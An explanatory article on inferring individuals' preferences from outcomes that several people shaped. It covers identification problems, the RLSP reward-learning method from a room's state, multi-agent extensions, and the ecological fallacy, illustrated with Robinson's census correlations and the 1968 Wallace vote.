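# Recovering individual preferences from outcomes that many people shaped

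## What it means to infer preferences from a shared outcome

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. The usual evidence is one person's choice. Someone who picks tea over coffee, for example, probably likes tea better. But many outcomes depend on several people, as when a household settles on a temperature or buyers and sellers arrive at a price. To learn what each person wanted, an observer who sees only the result has to reason backwards from it.

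*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) traces the textbook case of this difficulty in economics to Philip Wright, who wrote about the market for pig iron in 1915. The figures seemed to show buyers wanting more iron as the price rose. Wright pointed out that demand had been shifting, so the figures traced out the sellers' behaviour rather than the buyers' preferences.

The same problem now comes up in AI, because a machine that works around people has to act on what they want, and nobody can write all of it down. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a household robot whose owner, Alice, sends it to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. They suggest that the robot look for evidence in the room. Alice has been walking around in there and the vase is still intact, so she presumably cares about it. Their algorithm,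 Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference for one person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a carpet without footprints next to a paved path is evidence that people have avoided walking on the carpet.

With one resident, that's a reasonable guess. With four, the clean carpet might mean that all four care about it, or that one cares a great deal and pressures the others to keep it clean. The difference could matter for a robot that serves all four. Shah and colleagues suggest that future work could treat an environment as the creation of several people with different goals.

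Other systems start from richer evidence. Robots that rearrange household objects often rely on preference models built from human demonstrations, as Meng and Carreno-Medrano (2025) note in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*. With a demonstration, the demonstrator is known. *Towards Personalization of User Preferences in Partially Observable Smart Home Environments* (2021) proposes a system that has to recognise the occupants only from their adjustments to temperature and humidity. That system still sees each adjustment separately, whereas a shelf that a family has filled over ten years is harder to separate into individual choices.

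### The map from preferences to a shared state

Some vocabulary will help. A *shared state* is the observed condition of an environment that several agents have jointly produced, where an agent is anyone (or anything) that acts on its wishes. The *preference profile* is the list of every agent's preferences. An *influence weight* is how much one agent's or group's preferences count in producing the shared state. The last ingredient is a rule of interaction, meaning the way the agents' actions combine: by averaging, by majority vote, by whoever touched the dial last. Together they give

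s = F(θ₁, …, θₙ; w₁, …, wₙ; g)

where s is the shared state, θᵢ is what agent i wants, wᵢ is agent i's influence weight and g is the rule. Going forwards is easy in principle, since anyone who knows everything on the right can compute s. The observer has s, wants the θs, and so must run F in reverse.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour, has this form for a single agent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function of the agent's true reward, then groups all the rewards that would produce the same data. A learner with only those data cannot tell apart two rewards in the same group. Adding agents makes the groups larger, because an observer can change the preferences assumed for one agent, compensate by changing another's preferences or the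 weights, and still explain the same outcome.

### Two people and a thermostat

Suppose two people share a thermostat, and the setting is a weighted average of the temperatures they want:

setting = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Here a is the first person's preferred temperature, b is the second person's, and w is the first person's influence weight, from 0 to 1. The thermostat reads 21 degrees, and all of the following values of a, b and w fit that reading.

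| w | a | b | Check | Setting if the second person moves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 18 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 18 | 16.5 + 4.5 = 21 | 22 |
| 1 | 21 | anything | 21 + 0 = 21 | 21 |

In the first row, two people have equal say, and the reading is halfway between their preferences. In the next, the first person has more say and a milder preference. In the last row, the second person's term is zero times b, so the reading would be 21 whether that person wanted 15 degrees or 28. An observer therefore can't infer that person's preference from the reading.

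The three rows show only three of infinitely many possible explanations. For any w strictly between 0 and 1 and any value of a, setting b = (21 − w·a)/(1 − w) gives an explanation that fits the outcome.

This ambiguity may not matter if the machine only has to hold the temperature steady while both people are home. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the same point about rewards in general, that ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward leads to the same result downstream. The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. If the second person moves out, the three rows imply three different settings, and the machine can't tell from the old reading which one to choose.

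### Identification, and why more readings don't help

In Lewbel's thought experiment, an observer knows everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal. A quantity is *identified* if that knowledge and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The *identified set* contains every value consistent with the data and the assumptions. If the set contains only one value, the quantity is identified, or "point identified". If the set contains more than one value but still excludes some possibilities, the quantity is partially identified.

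Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, illustrate the idea with squares. Someone who knows only that a number's square is 4 cannot tell whether the number is 2 or −2. Those two values are the identified set, and assuming that the number is positive leaves only 2. Researchers usually summarise an identified set by its lowest and highest values, but this can mislead because, as *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) points out, the set may have gaps. Here the bounds are −2 and 2, but no number between them is possible.

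Collecting more observations of the same kind would not solve this problem. If the two people's wishes and weights stay fixed, a thousand readings of the thermostat will all be 21. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formally separating identification problems from statistical imprecision in 1949. Statistical imprecision shrinks as the sample grows, but an identification problem persists even when the sample grows without limit, and Manski advises that only better data, not more data, can ease it.

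Better data might come from evenings when only one person is home. Suppose the second person, home alone, sets the dial to 18. Then b = 18 and w·(a − 18) = 3, which rules out many combinations of a, b and w but still fits the first two rows of the table. If the first person, home alone on another evening, sets the dial to 24, then a = 24 and w = 0.5. This assumes that people want the same temperature alone as in company.

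Variation over time can help too, if the observer is willing to assume something about it. Basse and Bojinov pose a problem like the thermostat one, with two unknown averages and an unknown weight between them. In the thermostat case, if each person's wish varies independently from day to day with a variance of 1, the variance of the readings is w² + (1 − w)², which is 0.5, 0.625 and 1 for the three rows. With a long record, the observer could tell the rows apart, but still couldn't distinguish a weight of 0.75 from one of 0.25, and different pairs of a and b would still fit the same average reading. It also isn't obvious why two real people's wishes should vary independently and by equal amounts.

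Stronger assumptions give sharper but less believable conclusions, a general pattern Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Weak assumptions can still narrow the possibilities. Suppose nobody in this house wants less than 18 degrees or more than 26. If both people have equal say, each must want between 18 and 24. If the first person's weight is 0.75, that person must want between about 19.3 and 22, but the second could want anything from 18 to 26. The less influential person's preference therefore becomes harder to infer well before their weight reaches zero.

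### What the observer doesn't know

The thermostat has three kinds of unknown in it: what each agent wants, how much each agent counts, and how their actions interact.

Preferences are hard to recover even for one agent acting alone. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have long known that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and papers on partial identifiability show that this is true even with infinite data.

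Influence adds another ambiguity, because the thermostat can show the same temperature whether two people agree or one person controls the setting. If both want 21 degrees, it reads 21 for every possible w. If only the first person's preference counts and that person wants 21, it also reads 21, whatever the second person wants.

The formula above assumed a rule of interaction without stating it, so the rule is easy to overlook. If whoever wants it warmer always wins, a reading of 21 means that one person wants exactly 21 and the other wants 21 or less, which is a quite different identified set. Actual households don't seem to stick to a single rule. For *Thermostat wars?* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019), 112 people in Columbus, Ohio, kept diaries for two weeks about the temperature at home and any discussion of it. The researchers classified the discussions as agreements, compromises (the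 occupants disagreed at first but ended by agreeing) or conflicts (they disagreed throughout). Agreements and compromises both made an adjustment to the thermostat more likely that day, so a log of adjustments would over-represent days when people reached agreement. Sintov and colleagues also say that researchers, themselves included, often treat a household's energy use as if it showed what an individual occupant prefers. They collected diaries from only one person per household, after trying and failing to recruit pairs.

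People can mistake an effect of the voting rule for evidence of what voters want, even when they are told the rule. In a 2001 experiment, reported in *Threat and the Group Attribution Error*, Corneille, Yzerbyt and colleagues told Belgian students that 57% of a far-right party's local members had backed a plan for night security patrols. Some students read that the plan needed 50% and passed, others that it needed 67% and failed. On a nine-point scale, students rated a typical member's attitude to the plan at 6.70 when it passed and 5.63 when it failed. Nearly all of the gap came from students who had read that the party was strong in the town. Among the others, the ratings were 6.12 and 5.93, too close to count as a difference. People don't always make this mistake, but it is the one to worry about when inferring preferences from a shared outcome.

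Inferring preferences is even harder when agents take each other's choices into account. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study an observer who watches two players in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Even if the observer knows the players' strategies exactly, many different payoffs can explain them. For example, payoffs of zero for every outcome always fit, which would mean that neither player cares what happens. Barbara and colleagues therefore estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit and leave the choice among them for later.

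### What the observer might be trying to learn

So far the aim has been to recover a and b, the preferences of particular individuals. An observer might instead want only a group's average preference, or the distribution of preferences across the population, meaning how many people hold each one. Basse and Bojinov's framework separates "what we know" from "what we are trying to learn", which is useful because the same data can identify one of these targets but not the others.

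In the thermostat example, suppose the observer knows that w = 0.5. Then a + b = 42, so the average wish is identified as 21 degrees, but a and b are not. The distribution of wishes isn't identified either. Two people who both want 21 produce the same reading as a pair who want 24 and 18, though only the second pair is uncomfortable. If the observer instead knows that w = 0.75, even the average isn't identified, because wishes of 22 and 18, which average 20, fit the reading as well as wishes of 21 and 21. In this model, the shared state is guaranteed to equal the average wish only when everyone has equal weight.

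The right target depends on the use. A robot that tidies one person's desk needs that person's preferences. Someone sizing a heating system for a block of flats may need only the residents' average preference. To find out whether an arrangement suits most people but makes a few miserable, an observer needs the distribution of preferences rather than the average.

### Why ecological inference is relevant

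A closely related problem is *ecological inference*, which means estimating how members of each group behave using only group-level totals. Statisticians and political scientists have worked on it since 1950, when the sociologist W. S. Robinson warned against inferring individual behaviour from group figures. For example, an analyst might know what share of each district's voters belongs to a certain group and what share of the district voted for a candidate, and want to know how the group voted. Ballots are secret, so no official record links voters' group membership to their votes.

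Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, build their account on what they call the *accounting identity*: a unit's average outcome equals its groups' averages weighted by their shares of the population. For two groups in one district,

Y = X·B₁ + (1 − X)·B₂

where Y is the candidate's share of the vote, X is the first group's share of the voters, and B₁ and B₂ are the candidate's support within each group. This is the thermostat formula with the letters changed. If X is 0.4 and Y is 0.5, then support of 80% and 30% fits, and so does support of 20% and 70%.

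In an election, unlike the thermostat case, the analyst knows X, the groups' shares of the voters. Every ballot counts once, so a group's influence weight is its share, and the rule of interaction is addition. That removes two of the thermostat case's three unknowns, but the problem is still not solved because, as Kuriwaki and McCartan observe, each data point comes with two parameters to find. Another district adds one equation and two more unknowns, so collecting districts doesn't solve the problem unless the analyst also assumes something about how the groups' behaviour in one place relates to their behaviour in another.

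Ecological inference is a favourable test case for inferring individual preferences from shared outcomes. Its analysts know how much each person's vote counts and how the votes are combined, and they often have data from many districts with different mixes of people. A robot trying to infer a family's preferences from the state of their kitchen has only one kitchen to observe, and it hasn't been told whose preferences counted.

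## Learning preferences from the state of the world: the one-human method

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) addresses the easiest version of the kitchen problem, in which one person lives alone and nobody else has touched anything. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, introduce it through a simpler procedure that would take far too long to run. This procedure tests every reward function that the resident, Alice, might have. It simulates what she would have done under each one before the robot arrived, and keeps the reward functions that lead to the room as it now looks. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence of her preferences because few reward functions would leave it intact. Dust on the vase is almost no evidence because it would settle there under nearly all of them.

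### How the method works

Shah and colleagues work in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot knows the *dynamics*, meaning what happens after each possible action. It also has a list of *features*, which are numbers that describe a state, such as how many vases are broken. Alice's reward in state s is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s) = θ·f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. If the weight on broken vases is −2, Alice loses 2 points at each step for every broken vase. Learning what Alice wants means finding θ.

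The method also needs a model of how Alice acts. People make mistakes, so it treats her as *Boltzmann-rational*: she usually picks the better action, but errs more often when little is at stake. The probability that she takes action a in state s is

π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where Q(s, a) is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking a, and V(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If she has two actions and their Q values differ by 0.1, she picks the better one about 52% of the time. If they differ by 5, she picks it about 99% of the time.

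A robot that had watched Alice could now do ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by finding the θ that makes her observed actions most probable. This robot has only the final state, s₀. RLSP therefore adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), summed over all pasts of T steps that end in s₀

T is the number of steps Alice has been acting for. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a variant that treats the state as Alice's choice from all the states she could have left behind, but this variant also assumes one human.

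What remains is to find the θ that makes s₀ most probable. RLSP does this by gradient ascent: it starts with a guess, works out which small change to the weights would raise the probability fastest, makes that change and repeats. The direction of the change is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(past | θ)

which is an average over possible pasts, with the more probable ones counting for more. If chance plays no part in the dynamics, the term for each past is simple. It equals the features that Alice met in that past, minus the features she would have met on average if she had started from the same place with the currently guessed weights. Suppose the current guess implies that she would probably have broken the vase. No past that ends with an intact vase contains a broken one, so the difference is negative, and the weight on broken vases goes down. Shah and colleagues compute the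 sum by dynamic programming, which avoids listing every past separately, and use a prior that discourages large weights.

### Five test rooms

On its own, the inferred reward isn't much use. It makes s₀ look as good as possible, so a robot that maximised it would mostly stand still. Shah and colleagues instead gave the robot an instruction that left something out, and tested whether the inferred weights could fill the gap:

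θ_final = θ_Alice + λ·θ_spec

Here θ_spec is the instruction, written as reward weights, and λ sets how much it counts. The experiments compared RLSP with a robot that followed only the instruction, one penalized for changing any feature, and one that used *relative reachability*, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Room | Instruction alone | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
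|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Broke it | Avoided it | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Moving toy train | Failed | Broke the train | Avoided it | Avoided it |
| Apples, with no instruction | Acted arbitrarily | Did nothing | Picked none | Picked apples |
| Batteries, train mentioned | Succeeded | Succeeded if the penalty was small | Succeeded if the penalty was small | Succeeded |
| Batteries, train not mentioned | Let the train stop | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
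| Vase far from Alice's route | Broke it | Avoided it | Avoided it | Broke it |

The toy train shows why a general penalty for change can backfire. The train moves by itself, so the robot that was penalized for every change stepped on the train to keep it still. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because no preference about its position helped to explain s₀.

In the apple room, the basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket, and the robot went on picking them. RLSP also inferred a slight preference for carrying apples, which wasn't part of the true reward.

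The battery room has an identification problem even though only one person lives there. Alice started with two batteries, and the robot found one battery and a running train. She may have wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries. These explanations are nearly indistinguishable, and RLSP inferred some of each. This did no harm, since both are reasons to put the remaining battery in the train. The difference would matter if Alice sent the robot shopping, because a robot that thought she wanted fewer batteries might not buy any.

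In the last room, the vase stood far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. When the robot knew where Alice had started, RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, because she would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot then walked through the vase. When Shah and colleagues instead made every starting point equally likely, Alice passed the vase in some of the simulated pasts, and the robot avoided it.

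Oddly, the robot did better when it didn't know the starting point. When it did know, the intact vase was no evidence about Alice's wishes, so its inference was sound. But a weight of zero can mean either that Alice doesn't care or that there is no evidence, and the robot acted as if it meant the first. Shah and colleagues also describe a version that estimates a whole distribution over θ, which could distinguish the two cases. In early trials it was slower and noisier, and they reduced its output to an average anyway.

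The method also depends on the assumed value of T. If T is too short, Alice's few actions could have served many goals, so her reward stays uncertain. If T is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But RLSP gets worse at learning tasks, because someone who picked two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted apples much.

Shah and colleagues designed these rooms to illustrate the method's properties. The results show that the inference can work, but they don't measure how often it would work in a home.

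### Why it needs dynamics and features

A robot that doesn't know the environment's dynamics can't tell what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. For example, if it doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it has to explain a dusty vase by something Alice did, and may conclude that she wants the vase dusty.

The features limit what Alice could care about. If her reward could be any function, one that gives her 1 point for exactly this arrangement of the room and 0 for every other would explain s₀ perfectly. A robot that learned this reward would learn only to put everything back. A list of features rules out such explanations, but whoever writes the list decides in advance which parts of the room might matter to Alice.

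In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced some of these hand-built parts with learned ones. In their algorithm, Deep RLSP, a neural network learns the features by compressing and reconstructing states, mostly from recordings of random movement. Two other networks generate a plausible past by working backwards from s₀. One predicts which action led to a state, and the other predicts which state came before that action. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the beginning of that past, using the current estimate of θ, and compares the two runs. If vases stay intact in the backward run but break in the forward one, the weight on broken vases goes down.

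Deep RLSP matched the original method in the five rooms when it used the rooms' hand-written features. Lindner and colleagues then tried it with learned features on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained a controller on the true reward, took a single state from its behaviour, and tested whether an algorithm could recover the task from that state. The table gives average scores over three runs. "Matching the state" is a simpler method that ignores the past and rewards only resemblance to s₀. GAIL is an imitation method that also received the action taken and the state that followed.

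| Task | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the state | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

These results are mixed. The pendulum average has a standard error of 299, which is about what one good run and two failures would produce. On the other tasks, the method that ignored the past did better on average, apparently because one snapshot of a running cheetah, which includes the speed of each joint, is enough to specify running. Simulating the past helped more with balancing, a less obvious skill. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. The behaviour learned by matching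 the state looked nothing like balancing.

Deep RLSP also learns only the backward dynamics, so it still needs a simulator to run forwards. When Lindner and colleagues tried a learned forward model instead, the resulting behaviour worked in the model but not in the actual environment. The backward models were hard to train too, and errors built up when they ran for more than about ten steps.

### When the room isn't what Alice wanted

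Even with perfect dynamics and features, the state of a room may not reflect what its only resident wants. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a room that is messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the air but did nothing to put it there, so RLSP would not infer that preference. The method also treats s₀ as the end of Alice's plan, so if the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes keeping her belongings in boxes.

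The assumption of a single human is a more basic limitation, since billions of people act on the real world and don't all want the same things. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that many people shape a realistic environment, each constrained by the others, and think that learning from it will probably require new algorithms.

### The likelihood for several people

It isn't hard to write down what such an algorithm would have to compute. For n agents with weights θ₁ to θₙ, the probability of the shared state becomes

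p(s₀ | θ₁, …, θₙ) = Σ p(s₋T) · ∏ₜ [ π₁(a₁ₜ | sₜ) · … · πₙ(aₙₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a₁ₜ, …, aₙₜ) ]

The sum again runs over all pasts that end in s₀, but each past now includes everybody's actions. The first factor, p(s₋T), is the probability of the starting state. Each πᵢ is the probability of agent i's action given θᵢ, and P is the probability of the next state given everyone's actions. P includes both the influence weights and the rule of interaction, because it determines whose action prevails when two people's actions conflict.

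Using the formula is harder. If each person has five possible actions per step, four people have 625 possible combinations. People also anticipate each other, so π₁ may depend on θ₂ as well as θ₁. And if two people have the same abilities and influence, swapping their preferences leaves the probability of s₀ unchanged, so even a perfect calculation couldn't determine which of them wanted what.

### What the one-human model infers from a disagreement

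Suppose Alice now shares a room with Bob, and the only feature is whether the window is open (1) or shut (0). Alice's weight on an open window is 2 and Bob's is −2. Whoever touched the window last decided its position. Under the Boltzmann model, a person with weight θ leaves it open with probability e^θ/(1 + e^θ), which is 88% for Alice and 12% for Bob.

A robot comes in and finds the window open. Because it assumes there is only one resident, it infers that "the human" likes the window open, which is the opposite of what Bob wants. If Bob had been the last to pass the window, the robot would probably have inferred the opposite. With a standard normal prior, its estimate of θ would be about 0.4 in the first case and −0.4 in the second.

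More visits make the estimate more stable but don't correct it. If Alice and Bob are equally likely to have touched the window last, the robot will find it open half the time. Ignoring the prior, the one-human model that best fits this record has a weight of 0. It describes a single resident who doesn't care about the window, when the room has two residents who both care a good deal.

| Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Chance that Alice touched it last | Window open | Weight inferred for "the human" |
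|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | any | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | 75% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | any | 69% | 0.8 |

The first two rows give identical records, and so do the last two. A robot that knew there were two residents could at least treat both explanations as possible, but the one-human model can't represent the disagreement.

### When people agree

The one-human assumption causes fewer problems where people want the same thing. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest splitting each person's reward into a task, which differs between people, and a *frame*, which is what the person wants to keep unchanged. They expect the frame to be largely shared. In the notation above, θᵢ would equal θ_frame + θ_task,i, and everyone's behaviour would help estimate the frame.

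This seems reasonable for vases, which few people want broken. It is less convincing for windows and thermostats, where residents disagree about what to leave alone. Even a shared vase is weaker evidence about each person than it looks. Suppose a careful resident has a 2% chance of breaking the vase in a year, and a careless one 20%. The vase survives the year 92% of the time with four careful residents, 75% with three careful and one careless, and 41% with four careless. An intact vase favours "all careful" over "all careless" by more than 2 to 1, but over "one careless" by only about 1.2 to 1. The second comparison doesn't arise in a one-human model, because its single resident is either careful or careless.

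### Work since 2021

A search of work from 2022 to 2026 found no method that recovers several people's separate rewards from one final state. Related methods use more evidence or solve a different problem. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward for each agent, but it uses recordings of all the agents' actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the human already acts nearly optimally, but its method still relies on observing actions, and only one person's.

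Cognitive scientists studying how people reason about physical traces have come closer. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people pictures of rooms with two piles of cookie crumbs and asked whether one person or two had been there. Their model sums over single paths for one visitor and over pairs of paths for two, much as the n-agent likelihood does. Its estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.76, compared with 0.94 in an earlier experiment on where a single visitor had come from and was heading. The model estimates how many people were there but not what each wanted, and its two visitors never get in each other's way.

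*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) builds directly on RLSP. Its algorithm doesn't need to be given T, and it can start from a snapshot taken partway through somebody's plan. In one demonstration, it receives a single picture of a guard and a thief in a museum and must infer which is which and which door is the exit. The two agents have opposed goals, but both are visible, and the algorithm assumes from the start that one wants to escape and the other wants to catch them. Even so, when the two stood in symmetrical positions, it located the exit with confidence but couldn't tell the guard from the thief.

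## The ecological fallacy: why group patterns mislead about individuals

An observer who can't separate the preferences of the people in one room might compare many places instead. But if streets with more pensioners have more benches, for example, other people on those streets may have wanted them, so the comparison doesn't show that pensioners like benches, although they may. Social scientists use the term *ecological fallacy* for the error of reading a pattern among groups as a pattern among the individuals in them. "Ecological" here means that the data describe areas.

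### Robinson's census figures

The standard example is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth among people aged ten and over. Robinson calculated each correlation across individuals, then across states using each state's percentages, and then in the same way across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, which are groups of neighbouring states. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

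| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Among individuals, being Black and being an immigrant were each associated with illiteracy. About 16.3% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 2.7% of white people. Among immigrants, 9.9% were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of native-born people.

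The state percentages gave the right direction for race, though they made the relationship look much stronger. For foreign birth they gave the wrong direction. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, because immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born were more literate. An analyst who had only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. (Other researchers found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and that −0.526 should be about −0.46. The sign is still wrong.)

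An area's percentages don't show how much two traits overlap. In New England, 76,000 people were Black, 244,000 were illiterate and 4,000 were both. The first two totals would have been the same whether none or all of the 76,000 Black residents had been illiterate.

Researchers before Robinson had used correlations between areas to study how women voted, how Chicago voted and which young people became delinquent. They wanted to know about individuals but had no better data. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas can't substitute for correlations between individuals.

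### Splitting the association in two

A little algebra shows why. Let xᵢ be 1 if person i was born abroad and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be 1 if that person is illiterate. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages over everyone, and x̄_g and ȳ_g for the averages in person i's area, g. Each person's distance from the overall average has two pieces:

xᵢ − x̄ = (xᵢ − x̄_g) + (x̄_g − x̄)

The same goes for y. Now multiply the x distance by the y distance and average over everyone. The result is the *covariance*, which is positive when the two traits tend to occur together. Multiplying out gives four products, but two of them average to zero, because people's distances from their own area's average always cancel out. What remains is

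overall covariance = average of (xᵢ − x̄_g)(yᵢ − ȳ_g) + average of (x̄_g − x̄)(ȳ_g − ȳ)

The first average, the *within* part, compares people with others in the same area. The second, the *between* part, compares areas with each other. Area percentages reveal only the between part.

Suppose 200 people live in two villages of 100. Forty are immigrants, 40 are illiterate and 12 are both, so 30% of immigrants and 17.5% of natives are illiterate. The overall covariance between being an immigrant and being illiterate is 0.02 however these people are divided between the villages, but the division affects how much of that covariance is within villages and how much is between them.

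| Who lives where | North | South | Within | Between | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most immigrants in the more literate village | 30 immigrants, 10 illiterate | 10 immigrants, 30 illiterate | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Everyone spread evenly | 20 immigrants, 20 illiterate | 20 immigrants, 20 illiterate | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| All immigrants and all illiterate natives in the North | 40 immigrants, 40 illiterate | 0 immigrants, 0 illiterate | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

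The top row reproduces Robinson's reversal. Immigrants are more often illiterate overall, and can be within each village too, but the village with more immigrants has less illiteracy. In the bottom row, the village figures exaggerate the link between being an immigrant and being illiterate. The between-village part of this link depends on who lives near whom, which can raise or lower it.

Robinson wrote the same split in terms of correlations:

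r = r_w·√(1 − η_x²)·√(1 − η_y²) + r_e·η_x·η_y

Here r is the correlation among individuals, r_w is the correlation within areas and r_e is the correlation between areas. The quantity η_x² is the share of the variation in x that lies between areas, and η_y² is the same for y. Solving for r_e means dividing by η_x·η_y, which is usually small, so small differences in r_w produce large differences in r_e. Suppose r is 0.2 and a tenth of the variation in each trait lies between areas. Then r_e is 0.92 if r_w is 0.12, 0.2 if r_w is 0.2, and −0.7 if r_w is 0.3.

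*Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), which criticizes a study that used county-level data, includes an invented data set in which two variables correlate at 0.998 across group averages but at −0.072 across individuals.

The error has no reliable direction that an analyst could correct for. Robinson argued that correlations between areas (r_e) are usually too strong, because the correlation within areas (r_w) is never larger than the correlation in the whole population (r). But his own figures for foreign birth are an exception. They combine a positive r with a negative r_e, which the formula allows only if r_w is larger than r.

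### The Wallace vote in 1968

Robinson studied literacy, but votes are closer to the problem of inferring what people want. George Wallace ran for president in 1968 as a third-party candidate, on the most segregationist platform of the election, and won more than a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare his vote in each county with the county's Black share of the population. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties where that share was higher, but in North Carolina he did better in such counties. Someone who applied the North Carolina pattern to individuals would conclude that Black voters liked Wallace more than other voters did.

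Black voters almost unanimously rejected Wallace. In a survey from the time, 0.3% of Black respondents who said they had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. His votes came from white people, whose support for him was higher in the parts of North Carolina where more Black people lived.

| County | Black share of voters | White support for Wallace | Black support for Wallace | Wallace's total |
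|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 0% | 27% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 36% |

No Black voter in either county chose Wallace, yet his share of the vote is 9 points higher in the county where the Black share of voters is 30 points higher. Extending a straight line through the two counties gives an estimate of 54% support for Wallace in an all-Black county and 24% in an all-white one.

The total rises like this only if white support grows faster than the white share of voters shrinks. From A to B the white share falls by a third, from 90% to 60%, so white support has to grow by more than half, and here it doubles. In South Carolina, white support presumably didn't grow fast enough.

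Turnout affects the real figures because Kuriwaki and McCartan measure Wallace's votes as a share of all adults of voting age. If white people in some counties were more likely to vote, Wallace's share could be higher there even if white people liked him no more than elsewhere. This doesn't support the conclusion about Black voters, but it makes the size of the shift in white support less certain.

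More convincing evidence about white voters comes from data on individuals. *Contextual Models of Electoral Behavior* (Wright 1977) combined such data with area figures and found that white Southerners were more likely to support Wallace where more Black people lived nearby. Urbanization, education and living in Alabama, Wallace's home state, did not account for the effect. Wright attributed it to greater support for Wallace among the people around each voter and to voters' agreement with Wallace on the issues. *Racial Threat and Partisan Identification* describes a common explanation, that a dominant group becomes more hostile where a minority seems to threaten its position.

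Adjusting for other facts about the counties doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kuriwaki and McCartan extended the analysis to eleven former Confederate states and adjusted for state, farming, education and income. They still estimated that Wallace was about 10 points less popular with white voters than with everyone else.

### Sorting, place and boundaries

Group patterns can mislead for several reasons, one of which is that people choose where to live. The immigrants in Robinson's data moved to states where natives were already literate, perhaps because those states had more jobs. The state figures therefore reflected the natives' schooling, not an effect of immigrants on native literacy.

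Places also change the people who live in them. In *Revisiting Robinson*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the 1930 census data and found that the mix of races and birthplaces couldn't explain the differences in illiteracy between states. States with Jim Crow education laws, which segregated schools by race, had more illiteracy, and the effect was strongest for Black residents. When they allowed for differences between states, the individual-level link between illiteracy and race or birthplace became considerably weaker. They warn of an *individualistic fallacy*, attributing to personal traits what partly comes from the place. Robinson's correlation of 0.203 between race and illiteracy describes individuals correctly, but part of it reflects the schools that states gave them.

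Area data can't separate effects of a place from differences between its residents. Suppose a person's behaviour depends on their own group and on how common that group is locally:

yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + c·x̄_g

Averaging over everyone in the area gives

ȳ_g = a + (b + c)·x̄_g

so a comparison of areas reveals b + c but neither number alone. The line through the two invented counties has a slope of 0.3. That fits b = 0.3 and c = 0, which would mean that Black voters preferred Wallace. It also fits b = −0.5 and c = 0.8, which would mean that they liked him much less than their white neighbours did, but that everyone liked him more in places with more Black residents. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland stresses that this problem remains even for a researcher who cares only about the effect of the place.

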